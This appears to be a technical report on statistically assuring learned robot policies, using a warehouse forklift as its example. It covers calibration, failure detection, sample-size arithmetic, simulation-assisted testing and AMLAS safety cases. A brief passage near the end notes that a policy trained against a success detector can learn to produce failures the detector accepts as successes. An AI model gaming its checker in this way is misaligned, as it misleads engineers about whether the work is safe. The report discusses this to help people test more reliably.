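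Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the usual guarantee can give doctors a false sense of safety. The guarantee holds on average across calibration sets, as if a clinic collected a new set before each round of use, but a real clinic calibrates once, or rarely, and then applies the same threshold to many patients.

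In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue, covering nine tissue types, and calibrated it repeatedly with sets of 10, 50 or 200 images. The target coverage was 90%. With 10 images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that the Beta distribution predicts. With 200 images, almost none did.

Kladny and colleagues also say that guarantees for a single calibration become useful only with very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for a 90% target, since 29 examples are enough if the clinic accepts larger sets of possible diagnoses. The objection is stronger for rare diseases, because most of the diseases in the SHEPHERD test group had only one patient.

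### Adding unlabelled examples

A truck's cameras record many images that nobody has time to label. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score*, use such images to make calibration more stable. Their method, SemiCP, scores each unlabelled image as if the network's top answer were right. These scores are too low, because the top answer is sometimes wrong. To correct each score, SemiCP finds the labelled image with the closest top-answer score and adds the difference between that image's true score and its top-answer score.

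Suppose the top answer for an unlabelled image has a probability of 80%, which gives a score of 0.2. In the closest labelled example, the top answer scored 0.22 but was wrong, and the right answer scored 0.9. The method adds the difference, 0.68, to 0.2, so the estimated score is 0.88. It then calculates the threshold from all the scores together.

Zhou and colleagues used 10 labelled images and 4,000 unlabelled ones from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The average gap between actual and target coverage fell from 6.4 percentage points to 1.1, and the average set shrank from 1.6 answers to 1.27. However, the classifiers had trained on the full training set, so only the calibration used few labels.

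The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled images are independent draws from the same distribution. Consecutive frames from a truck's camera would break this assumption, because they are nearly identical. The method also assumes that the scores vary smoothly, and it works only for classification.

A small labelled set can also fail to reveal the network's mistakes. A network that is right 85% of the time has about a 20% chance of being right on all 10 labelled images. Every correction is then zero, and the method treats the network's top answer as correct for all 4,000 unlabelled images. More unlabelled images cannot fix this, because the theory allows a bias that remains however many there are.

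### When conditions change

The guarantee fails under distribution shift because a new score is no longer equally likely to take every position in the ranking. Suppose the engineers calibrate the truck by day and get 90.5% coverage. At night the floor markings are harder to see, so the right place gets lower probabilities and coverage falls to 60%. If 5% of moves take place at night, overall coverage is still 89%, which looks acceptable even though the set omits the right place in 40% of night moves.

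Engineers can calibrate separately for each set of conditions, but each set needs its own examples. If they divide 60 examples equally among the four combinations of day or night and bare or wrapped pallets, each group has 15. Even if they set the threshold at the largest of 15 scores, they can be 95% confident of only about 82% coverage. Separate calibration also cannot help with conditions that nobody anticipated. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues expect calibration data and real-use data to differ somewhat, and recommend checking coverage on new data.

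Large pre-trained networks can handle a shift in the data better, but they may lose this advantage when adapted to a specialised task. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six networks on ordinary photographs and 97 collections of altered or more difficult images. The three most recent networks were underconfident on the ordinary photographs. As image corruption lowered accuracy, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, while the older networks became more overconfident.

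Recalibration could remove this margin. Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary photographs raised the ECE of one recent network by 3.4 percentage points on the most heavily corrupted images. The margin also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues adapted networks to pictures of skin lesions. In every network they tested, the ECE rose along with the error rate. They think the earlier robustness came from pre-training on vast numbers of similar images. A forklift model fine-tuned on a few local demonstrations could also lose it.

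### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs looks for situations unlike those in the examples. One common type turns each image into a list of numbers and measures its distance from the nearest training image. Engineers hold out n normal images and set the alarm threshold at the largest distance among them. (The variance of a Gaussian process can also act as an alarm, since it grows away from the data.)

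By the same ranking argument, a new normal image will set off the alarm with probability 1/(n + 1). With 20 normal examples, that is one false alarm in 21 moves, or about one a day. Reducing the rate to 1 in 100 takes 99 examples. These figures hold only if the detector checks once per move. If it checked ten images a second and raised a false alarm on 1% of them, the truck would stop about every ten seconds. Engineers should therefore use the largest distance in each complete move, so that a move counts as one example.

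This kind of detector is good at detecting large visible changes, such as a dirty lens or pallets at night when all the examples show daylight. It can miss a cracked board that covers only a few pixels, and it cannot detect a wet floor that looks dry. When normal examples are few, it will also flag harmless changes, such as a new colour of pallet. Raising the threshold to avoid these false alarms makes the detector miss more real problems.

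Engineers cannot tell from normal examples how many dangerous inputs the detector will catch. If it flags all 29 of 29 independent images of film-wrapped pallets, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such pallets under the same conditions. They cannot infer from this how often it will catch ladders or people in rain capes.

### Setting the forklift's threshold

The truck needs a confidence figure for the whole move, but a VLA may not provide one. Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs that choose movements from a fixed list and give each choice a probability. They averaged these probabilities and compared the average with whether the task succeeded, in 500 simulated attempts per group of tasks. They used simulation because collecting enough data on real robots to study calibration would have been too expensive. A model such as π0, which produces continuous movements, would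 need another way to estimate confidence.

In the tests that measured confidence throughout a task, confidence became more informative until about halfway, then often less so. After knocking an object over, a robot could still be highly confident about its next movement, even though the task could no longer succeed. For one model, averaging the initial confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut the calibration error by up to about 40%.

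Zollo and Zemel also sketched a rule for stopping. The robot halts if it is close to an object and its confidence is in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle down. In another attempt, which succeeded, confidence fell below the threshold during a grasp. These were selected examples, and the stages depended on each attempt's final length, which a working robot would not know in advance.

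A forklift's planner specifies the next step, so engineers can set a separate threshold for each step. The best times to check are before the truck picks up the pallet and just before it lowers the load, because an operator can still correct the move easily. Once the pallet is down, the truck should use a camera to compare the pallet's position with the mark, since the policy's confidence may stay high after a mistake.

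The engineers need recorded errors to set a threshold that catches most errors. If they choose a threshold that would have triggered a call on all of 29 independent misplacements, they can be 95% confident that it will catch at least 90% of future ones under the same conditions. At an error rate of 3%, collecting 29 misplacements takes about 970 moves, or 48 working days. If the threshold also causes far too many calls, the truck needs a better confidence score.

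Until they have those records, the engineers can use a threshold that makes the truck call the operator often. Before the operator answers each call, the truck should record where it would have put the pallet. Otherwise the engineers will not learn whether the call was necessary, and their data on errors will leave out the uncertain moves. They can use these records to choose a less cautious threshold, but they then have to test it on new moves, because a threshold usually performs better on the moves used to choose it than on others.

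## Testing with few real trials

Once the engineers have set the truck's thresholds, they need to measure how often the complete system fails, including its guard and its calls to the operator. The placement target alone requires 299 moves without a failure. Robotics teams usually run only 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). Several statistical methods can get more information from a small number of trials, but they cannot make up for a badly planned test.

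### Planning the test

The engineers first list the operating conditions, including the aisles, hours, pallet types, loads and lighting, and how often each occurs. A policy's failure rate can depend heavily on conditions. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested policies for simulated robots in 10,000 episodes per setting. One policy failed in 2.9% of episodes under ideal conditions, but in 68% when they added random noise, at a setting of 10%, to both its sensor readings and its commands.

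Next, the engineers define a failure. GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the machine either does not complete the task or breaks a safety limit. A test that counted only misplaced pallets would pass a truck that never moved. For one simulated car, the upper bound was 2.0% for task failures and 3.4% for safety failures. Each was within the 5% limit, but the bound for failures of either kind was 5.1%, so the policy failed.

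For the forklift, a failure might be a pallet outside its mark, a move that takes more than ten minutes, or an approach within half a metre of a foam dummy. Contact with people has a much stricter target and needs its own evidence. The engineers must also decide how to count calls to the operator, because otherwise a truck that called on every move could have a perfect record.

The developers then freeze the system, including the policy's parameters, the thresholds, the guard and the cameras. A computer draws the test cases at random, in the proportions expected in use, because people tend to choose convenient ones. Someone outside the development team keeps the list until the day of the test, so the developers cannot tune the truck to it.

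A random mix of cases gives one average failure rate. To show that the truck meets its target by day and by night, with bare and wrapped pallets, the engineers need a separate test for each of the four combinations. Each test adds another chance of passing a bad truck. GS and colleagues therefore divide the permitted chance of error equally among the settings (a Bonferroni correction). With four combinations and an overall limit of 5%, each test may have only a 1.25% chance of error. Meeting that limit takes 437 failure-free moves per combination, or 1,748 in all.

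Finally, the engineers choose when the test will stop. Suppose a tester compares two equally good policies, applies a standard 5% test at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant difference. The tester then has about a 14% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist.

### What 39 successes in 50 trials show

Suppose a truck places 39 of 50 pallets correctly. This is 78%, the same rate as the neurosymbolic system's score on the four-block Towers of Hanoi. The exact interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with the result. Its ends, L and U, satisfy

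P(39 or more successes | L) = 0.025 and P(39 or fewer successes | U) = 0.025

where the probabilities come from the binomial distribution for 50 independent trials. Solving the equations gives about 64% and 88%. If the engineers repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true rate.

A common shortcut is to take the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it gives a similar range, 67% to 89%. But after 50 successes in 50 trials, it gives 100% to 100%, while the exact interval is 93% to 100%. GS and colleagues use the exact interval because the shortcut is unreliable near 0 and 1, where most safety targets lie.

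The result is easily enough to reject the truck. Even at the favourable end of the range, it misplaces more than 11 pallets in 100, and the target allows one. Rejecting a poor system usually takes far fewer trials than approving a good one. Three misplaced pallets in 50 moves would be strong evidence against the truck, because a truck that met the target would misplace three or more only about 1.4% of the time.

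The result does not show that this truck is better than one that placed 33 of 50 pallets correctly, because two trucks that both succeed 72% of the time would differ by six or more successes in about one in five comparisons. The interval also applies only to the frozen system and the conditions of the test.

### Stopping a test early

A sequential test lets the tester look at the results after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one for deciding whether a new policy is better than an old one. In each trial, the old policy gets a score r₀ and the new one a score r₁, both between 0 and 1. The tester keeps a running measure of evidence X, which starts at 1, and updates it with

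X_new = X_old × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each trial counts. The method adjusts ξ during the test, using only earlier results. The tester stops and declares the new policy better when X reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false result. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

Suppose ξ stays at 0.5. X grows by half whenever the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, and halves when the reverse happens. If both succeed or both fail, X does not change. Eight wins without a loss would take X from 1 to about 25.6 and end the test. With ξ = 1, five wins would be enough, but a single loss would reduce X to zero, where it would stay.

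The rule works for the same reason that a gambler cannot expect to profit from a fair game. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, however the tester chooses ξ. A gambler who starts with £1 in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so the tester can check after every trial without raising the error rate above 5%. (The paper's theorem states the result as the probability that the new policy is no better once the test has declared it better. That is a different quantity, and the proof outlined there supports only the gambler's version.)

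Snyder and colleagues applied the method to recorded trials from the Toyota study, comparing fine-tuned policies with ones trained from scratch on five simulated and five real tasks.

| | Trials in the original plan | Needed with success or failure only | Needed with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,488 | 598 |
| Real robot | 500 | 388 | 286 |

Partial credit, which scores each run by the steps it completed, reduced the number of trials by 70% in simulation, the largest reduction, and by 43% on the real robot. Recording only success or failure on the real robot reduced it by 22%. Most of the reduction came from easy comparisons. Comparing policies on setting the breakfast table took 12 trials per policy with partial credit, while one of the other real tasks produced no decision after all 50.

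Partial credit measures progress, and a policy can sometimes make more progress by taking more risks. A forklift could score higher by driving past people that a more cautious forklift would have stopped for. Testers therefore need to include safety in the score. They also need to set the scoring rules before the trials begin. The method also requires the trials to be independent.

Comparing two policies does not establish either one's failure rate, so the better one may still be too dangerous to use. The same kind of test can check a failure rate, but it saves trials only when the truck is bad. To test whether the truck misplaces fewer than 1 pallet in 100, the tester can multiply X by at most 1/0.99 after each success. X then takes 299 successes to reach 20, as many as the ordinary test needs. With a bad truck, the tester can stop at the first failure. A truck that misplaces 1 pallet in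 20 would take 20 moves on average to fail.

### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator may be consistently too generous or too harsh. Badithela and colleagues correct for this with SureSim, which pairs each real trial with a simulation of the same scene. In its simplest form, the estimated success rate is

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum is the average result of N extra simulated trials. The second is the simulator's average error over the n pairs, where Yᵢ is the result of real trial i and fᵢ is the result of the simulated trial paired with it.

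Suppose the forklift succeeds in 54 of 60 real moves (90%) and in 57 of the 60 paired simulations (95%). The simulator therefore overestimates the success rate by five percentage points. In 2,000 further simulated moves, the forklift succeeds 93% of the time, so subtracting five points gives a corrected estimate of 88%. This is lower than the 90% from the real trials because the 60 paired scenes happened to be slightly easier than average.

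More simulated trials reduce the uncertainty in the simulated average but not in the correction, which comes from only 60 pairs of real and simulated results. The method improves on using the real trials alone only if the differences between paired results vary less than the real results do. If real and simulated results have equal variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that picked up about 120 different objects, most of them toy kitchen items. For a policy trained only to move a tomato, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%. With 60 real trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval shrank from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. For a fine-tuned π0 model, the correlation was 0.59, and simulation reduced the number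 of real trials needed by just over 20%.

When they dropped the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved no real trials. The other three positions were easy both in reality and in simulation, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The team had already tried carefully to make the pairs match by scanning the background, matching the random seeds and averaging the simulated results over many slightly different starting positions. They had to take the extra simulated objects from a public library, so these may differ from the real ones in ways the correction does not cover.

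This dependence on correlation is a serious problem for reliable systems. If a truck fails once in 100 moves, there is about a 55% chance that 60 real moves will include no failures. If all 60 succeed both in reality and in simulation, the correction is zero, but the engineers cannot rule out that the simulator misses failures in up to 4.9% of moves. A million more simulations would not lower that limit, so the engineers still could not show that the truck meets a 1% target.

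### Searching for failures

Engineers can also use a simulator to search for failures. They simulate a batch of moves, pick out those that came closest to failing, choose the next batch from similar conditions, and repeat. This soon produces many examples of failure, which help the developers improve the truck. But the failure rate in such a search is much higher than the rate in use, because the engineers chose difficult conditions.

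Importance weights correct for this. If a scene x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate is

rate = (1/n) Σᵢ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose 5% of real moves take place in poor light, and the engineers set half of 1,000 simulated moves in poor light. Each of these gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each move in good light gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If the truck fails 50 times, always in poor light, the raw failure rate is 5%, but the weighted estimate is 50 × 0.1/1,000, or 0.5%. In this example, 1,000 weighted trials are as precise as about 10,000 ordinary ones.

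The estimate depends on the engineers knowing how common each condition is. If poor light makes up 10% of moves, the true failure rate is 1%, twice the estimate. Badithela and colleagues mention earlier work that used importance weights to test a self-driving policy, and warn that the result can be biased because the real mix of environments is hard to model. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such approaches typically need validated models or similarly detailed information.

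A narrow search can also miss whole types of failure. If the engineers run 990 of the 1,000 moves in poor light, only ten are left for good light. Ten moves without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 26% in the conditions where the truck does most of its work. If one of the ten failed, its weight of 95 would add 9.5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. Engineers should keep a reasonable share of ordinary scenes in the test, and repeat some of the simulated failures on the real truck with foam dummies to check that they also happen in reality.

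### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The truck may have a good record from other sites, and its developers may have tested its parts carefully. Bayesian inference can use this evidence to set a starting probability for every possible failure rate, then update these probabilities after each trial. But few engineers could justify a full set of starting probabilities, and an optimistic set can decide the result before the test begins.

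Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief before the test, such as 90% confidence that the truck misplaces at most 1 pallet in 1,000. Many sets of starting probabilities fit this statement, and the calculation uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

Suppose the engineers want to claim that the truck misplaces at most 1 pallet in 100. In the least favourable case, a good truck fails exactly once in 1,000 moves, which makes a clean run as unlikely as the statement allows. A bad truck fails only just more often than once in 100, which makes a clean run as likely as possible. The confidence after n moves without a failure is then

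C = a(1 − g)ⁿ / [a(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where a is the starting confidence (0.9), g is the failure rate it refers to (0.001) and b is the rate in the claim (0.01). Salako and Muhammad derive this formula as part of a more general result.

With these figures, C reaches 95% after 83 clean moves, 72% fewer than the ordinary test needs. Unlike the ordinary test's 95%, this is the probability that the truck meets the target, given the starting confidence. If the starting confidence is 75%, the truck needs 204 clean moves. At 50%, it needs 326, more than if the engineers had ignored the earlier evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds the same pattern for driverless cars, where fairly high starting confidence could reduce the required test miles to a feasible number.

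The earlier evidence also has to support a stricter failure rate than the one in the claim. If the engineers are 90% sure only that the truck meets the 1-in-100 target, then in the least favourable case a truck that meets the target and one that misses it have almost the same failure rate. The engineers can't distinguish the two from any number of moves without a failure, so their confidence stays at 90%.

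The main risk is that the starting confidence is wrong. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing it on independent tests, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable systems. They also suggest using formal methods for questioning experts. Forklifts taught separately at other sites may not count as comparable systems.

Under this method, a single failure can reduce the worst-case confidence to zero. This happens if the engineers allow that a good truck might almost never fail, because one misplaced pallet is then nearly proof that this truck is not a good one. They can avoid this by ruling out implausibly low failure rates. If they assume that no truck fails less often than once in 10,000 moves, the test with one misplaced pallet needs 539 moves instead of 83.

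Records that leave out details of failures can make a system appear safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a driverless car that can either miss a danger or intervene when there is none. Under one set of assumptions, a single failure of a known type permanently reduces worst-case confidence in the monitor to zero. If the log shows only that some failure occurred, confidence can recover under the same assumptions after enough trials without failure. A forklift's log should likewise record missed people separately from needless stops.

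Correlated trials are another problem. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. If an assessment allows for correlation and the earlier evidence is weak, more failure-free runs can lower the worst-case confidence, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). This is probably because a tester would also see a very long clean run if each trial largely repeated the one before.

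### Certifying a policy from its training environments

A PAC-Bayes bound lets developers train a policy and certify it on the same environments. An environment might be one arrangement of obstacles or, for the forklift, one layout of racks and pallets. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) introduced this approach for robots and tested it in hardware on a small drone flying among obstacles.

The method works with a probability distribution over policies. The developers choose a starting distribution, the prior, without looking at the training environments. Training then shifts probability towards the policies that do well, and the robot draws its policy at random from the final distribution. A common form of the bound is

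R ≤ R̂ + √[(D + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

Here R is the average failure rate in new environments, R̂ is the average failure rate in the N training environments, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. It is zero if the distribution has not changed, and about 5 if training has narrowed an evenly weighted set of candidates to one in every 148, because ln 148 ≈ 5.

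With 100 training environments, a divergence of 5 and 99% confidence, the logarithm in the bound is ln 2,000, or about 7.6. Adding the divergence gives 12.6, and the square root of 12.6/200 is about 0.25. A policy that failed in 5% of its training environments could therefore fail in up to 30% of new ones.

A better prior reduces D, because training then has less to change. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) learns the prior from expert demonstrations and then uses a fresh set of environments to improve and certify the policy. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) builds the prior using models that generate artificial environments. But even a perfect prior, with D = 0, would reduce the added term only from 0.25 to 0.19, because most of that term comes from the small number of environments.

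To reduce the added term to 0.01, the developers would need about 80,000 environments with D = 5, or 54,000 with D = 0. A tighter version of the bound requires far fewer when failures are rare. If the policy fails in none of its training environments, about 1,400 are enough to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 with D = 5. A separate test of the finished policy needs 459 new environments to support the same limit at the same 99% confidence. PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore most useful when environments are too scarce to divide between training and testing and a fairly loose guarantee is acceptable.

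The guarantee fails if the training environments are not independent draws from the conditions of use. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) calls how the data are generated central to a meaningful guarantee. A hundred moves in one warehouse with the same layout are much closer to one environment than to 100. The guarantee also applies to a randomly chosen policy, so developers cannot pick their favourite afterwards and claim the same guarantee for it.

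### Faults that invalidate a test

Reusing test cases makes a system look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a policy on the same 50 cases and keeps the best. If every version really succeeds 80% of the time and their results vary independently, the best one will score about 90% by luck. The team needs new cases to measure the version it has chosen.

Retries have a similar effect. A truck that succeeds 80% of the time will appear to succeed 96% of the time if the operator allows a second attempt after each failure. Discarding failed runs because of a suspected camera fault also inflates the success rate if successful runs with the same fault are kept. Before the test, engineers should list the valid reasons for repeating a run, then apply them to successes and failures alike.

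If testers run the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, they can't tell whether the policy or the lighting caused a difference in results. Badithela and colleagues point out that small changes in lighting or object placement can alter the outcome even when a robot starts from the same position. Testers can reduce the problem by running the trials of both policies in random order and recording the light level.

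A success detector, the software that judges whether a robot has completed its task, can also be wrong. Teams often use one because watching every trial takes too long. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour, from human observers to the robot's own confidence, and found that methods requiring less time and fewer resources generally provide less information about whether the task succeeded. Papers also report the detector's error rate much less often than the policy's success rate.

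In one reported case, a large pre-trained model used to check recordings of a robot classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Exact rules for judging success can also fail, because they may rely on object positions that a simulator provides exactly but a real camera can only estimate. A rule that checks only the final position will accept a trial in which the truck rammed the pallet into a rack before setting it down on the mark.

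Missed failures can let a bad truck pass. A truck that misplaces 2% of its pallets has only a 0.2% chance of completing 299 moves without a failure, but if the detector misses half of the misplaced pallets, the chance of passing rises to 5%. False alarms can make a good truck fail. If the detector wrongly rejects 1% of good placements, even a perfect truck has a 95% chance of failing the test. Reviewing the reported failures by hand removes the false alarms but not the missed failures, so someone also needs to check a random sample of the reported successes.

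Engineers can measure the detector's errors and allow for them. If the detector catches all 29 misplaced pallets in a test, that supports a detection rate of at least 90%, as with the threshold for calling the operator. The truck must then complete 332 moves without a reported failure, instead of 299, to support the 1-in-100 target. The combined confidence is at least 90%, as it was for the separate tests of the policy and its guard.

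The detector's accuracy depends on the kind of video it is given. Wan and colleagues cite a study in which a detector's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between videos generated by a world model and recordings of the same tasks. They recommend reporting missed failures and false alarms separately, with the number and kind of labelled runs behind each figure.

A detector that helped train the policy is a particularly poor choice for testing it. Training rewards whatever the detector accepts, including its mistakes, so the policy may learn to produce failures that the detector counts as successes. Wan and colleagues propose comparing the improvement measured by the training detector with the improvement measured by other detectors not used in training. If measured success rises from 60% to 90% with the training detector but from 60% to 75% with the others, only half of the gain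 is confirmed. For the placement test, the forklift's engineers have the simpler option of measuring each pallet's position by hand, which takes about a minute per move, or five hours for all 299.

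## Making the safety case and meeting the rules

Someone has to decide whether the truck may work among people, and good test results do not settle the question. A safety case sets out the reasons for the decision. It begins with a claim, for example that the truck misplaces at most 1 pallet in 100 in the east hall by day. The evidence might be 299 moves without a misplaced pallet. The argument is that this evidence supports the claim because a computer chose the moves at random, someone measured every pallet by hand, and nobody has changed the truck since.

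*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes direct claims of safety from claims that hold only within stated limits, such as a validated range of conditions. Engineers with fifty demonstrations can rarely defend a claim without limits, and much of their work is choosing limits narrow enough for the evidence to support the claim.

### AMLAS with a tiny data set

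AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that deals with a machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a public example for a system that brakes for pedestrians. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning from a fixed data set, and it sets no minimum number of examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to learning by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as its example.

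During **scoping**, engineers decide which safety requirements the learned component has to meet. Hawkins and colleagues allow less demanding requirements where a conventional component provides backup. Engineers should use such backup as much as they can when data are scarce. If a laser scanner and a simple program stop the forklift for people, the learned policy only has to place pallets correctly.

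**Safety requirements.** Next, the engineers make each requirement measurable, such as placing a pallet within 5 cm of its mark at any light level between two stated values. Machine-learning developers often leave requirements implicit in the data, which Hawkins and colleagues consider a serious problem for rare events. Fifty demonstrations contain almost no rare events, so the engineers have to write down the requirements for such events.

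**Data.** AMLAS requires separate data for development, the developers' own tests and independent verification. If the engineers split 50 demonstrations into 30, 10 and 10, the ten used for verification could not rule out a failure rate of 26%, even with no errors. The engineers should therefore use nearly all the demonstrations for training and collect the verification data by running the finished truck.

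The data also have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations of sign, weather, time of day and obstruction for a system that reads road signs. The forklift might face three pallet types, with or without film, three light levels, three load ranges and four marked places. That makes 216 combinations, of which fifty demonstrations can cover at most 23%. Carefully chosen demonstrations could still include every pairing of two conditions, but they could easily miss a fault that appears only when film, poor light and a heavy load occur together.

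AMLAS does not require complete coverage, but the engineers have to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable. They can exclude a missing combination from the operating conditions, or argue that prior knowledge covers it. For example, a symmetry might justify leaving one direction of travel out of the data. If they rely on a pre-trained model, they also have to explain why its training data are relevant to their warehouse, which is difficult when nobody knows exactly what those data contain.

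Balanced data and accurate labels matter more when there are few examples. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data were 93.6% male. With 50 patients, the same proportion would leave about three women. Hawkins and colleagues also cite a study of eye disease in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote. With only 50 examples, experts have time to discuss every label.

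The central claim at this stage is that the data are sufficient. When the data set is tiny, the engineers should split this into two claims. The first is that the demonstrations and prior knowledge are enough to learn the task. The engineers can check this by training on 20, 30, 40 and 50 demonstrations to see whether performance is still improving, although reliably detecting a rise from 90% to 95% would take over 400 trials of each version. The second is that the test data are enough to show that the truck learned the task. A better pre-trained model can strongly support the first claim, but it adds no evidence for the second.

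**Learning.** The developers record how they chose and trained the model. For a fine-tuned VLA, the record should identify the exact base model and list every version they tried, because the best of many versions may have scored well by chance.

**Verification.** A separate team tests the model against every safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification data to concentrate on difficult conditions that test the model's limits. The team also needs a random set of moves to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, and both sets must fit within a small budget.

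During deployment, the engineers install the model, test the whole system and predict which errors the model will make, so that the rest of the system can tolerate them. After fifty moves without a failure, they have no real errors to base those predictions on.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a car can compensate for errors on single images by taking the majority result from several. If each of five images were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But consecutive images are nearly identical, and if all five were always right or wrong together, the majority would be right only 80% of the time.

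### A safety case for the forklift

The overall claim might be that the forklift is acceptably safe for moving pallets of up to 1,000 kg in the east hall, on a dry, level floor, at no more than 2 metres per second. Three narrower claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| The truck misplaces at most 1 pallet in 100 | 299 random moves without a misplaced pallet | The test period may not represent the whole year |
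| The truck touches a person in at most 1 move in 10,000 | Counts of people entering its path, staged encounters with dummies, and brake tests | Dummies may not stand or move as people do |
| Staff will withdraw the truck if its performance or surroundings get worse | Tests with a dirty lens, a wet floor and other planned faults, and practice withdrawals | Some changes affect nothing that the staff or sensors check |

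Testing the second claim directly would take nearly six years. The engineers can shorten this by assuming that the policy never avoids people and testing only the guard. Suppose site records show that someone enters the truck's path in 1 move in 20. The contact target is then met as long as the guard fails in no more than 1 in 500 of these encounters. The engineers can support that limit by commanding the truck to drive at a dummy 1,497 times and seeing no guard failures, which takes 30 working days at 50 tests a day.

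This approach also tests the guard without collecting the policy's own errors. The result does not depend on which mistakes it makes, provided the staged commands cover the speeds and turns the policy can use.

The tests with dummies are the weakest part of the safety case because they cover only the scenes the engineers think to stage. Suppose that in 1% of real encounters someone is crouching behind a pallet, and the guard always misses them. The truck would then touch someone in 1 move in 2,000, five times the target. If the engineers did not stage that scene, all 1,497 test encounters could still succeed. People who work in the warehouse should therefore help write the list of scenes, and the engineers should compare it with recordings of how people move there.

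The count of encounters can also go out of date. If the warehouse hires seasonal staff and people enter the truck's path in 1 move in 10, the same guard allows twice as many contacts, although the truck has not changed. Monitoring must therefore cover how often people enter the truck's path as well as how the truck behaves.

### What neurosymbolic structure adds

With explicit rules, the safety case can include evidence that a single large network cannot provide, such as an expert's review of the planning rules and a computer check of the planning model. Engineers can also test the object recogniser, the planner and each skill separately, and keep much of the evidence for one part when they change another.

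Testing each part separately doesn't necessarily reduce the number of trials. If the forklift has four parts and may fail once in 100 moves, each part might be allowed to fail once in 400. Showing this takes 1,197 failure-free trials of each part, while testing the whole forklift takes 299 failure-free moves.

A system with explicit rules can still use reasoning shortcuts, so the safety case also needs a claim that each important symbol means what it should, such as "when the truck reports that its forks are empty, they are empty". Supporting a claim that this report is wrong at most 1 time in 100 requires 299 independent scenes in which the truck reports empty forks, with every report correct.

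DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme called ANSR to develop neurosymbolic systems that people can justifiably trust. The call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), defines a trustworthy system as one that withstands both natural changes and deliberate attacks, has an assurance framework that combines different kinds of evidence about its safety, and behaves predictably with respect to a specification. The main test case is an autonomous surveillance mission in a crowded city, for which training data are sparse.

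The call set a target of a tenfold improvement over existing methods. It projected that those methods would recognise objects with 60% accuracy after training on a moderate amount of data, so a tenfold cut in errors would give 96%. When a separate team changed the scenes, for example by altering how people and vehicles moved, performance was to fall by less than 5%.

These targets are ambitious for city surveillance but weak for a forklift. If a forklift placed 99% of pallets correctly in familiar scenes and lost 5% of that performance in new ones, it would go from misplacing one pallet in 100 to misplacing about six.

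One experiment planned for the first phase was to test safe manoeuvres assuming perfect perception. This is a reasonable way to develop a planner, but it does not test whether the symbols are right. Later phases were to combine perception with planning and end with live exercises. On the call's timetable, the programme would finish around January 2027.

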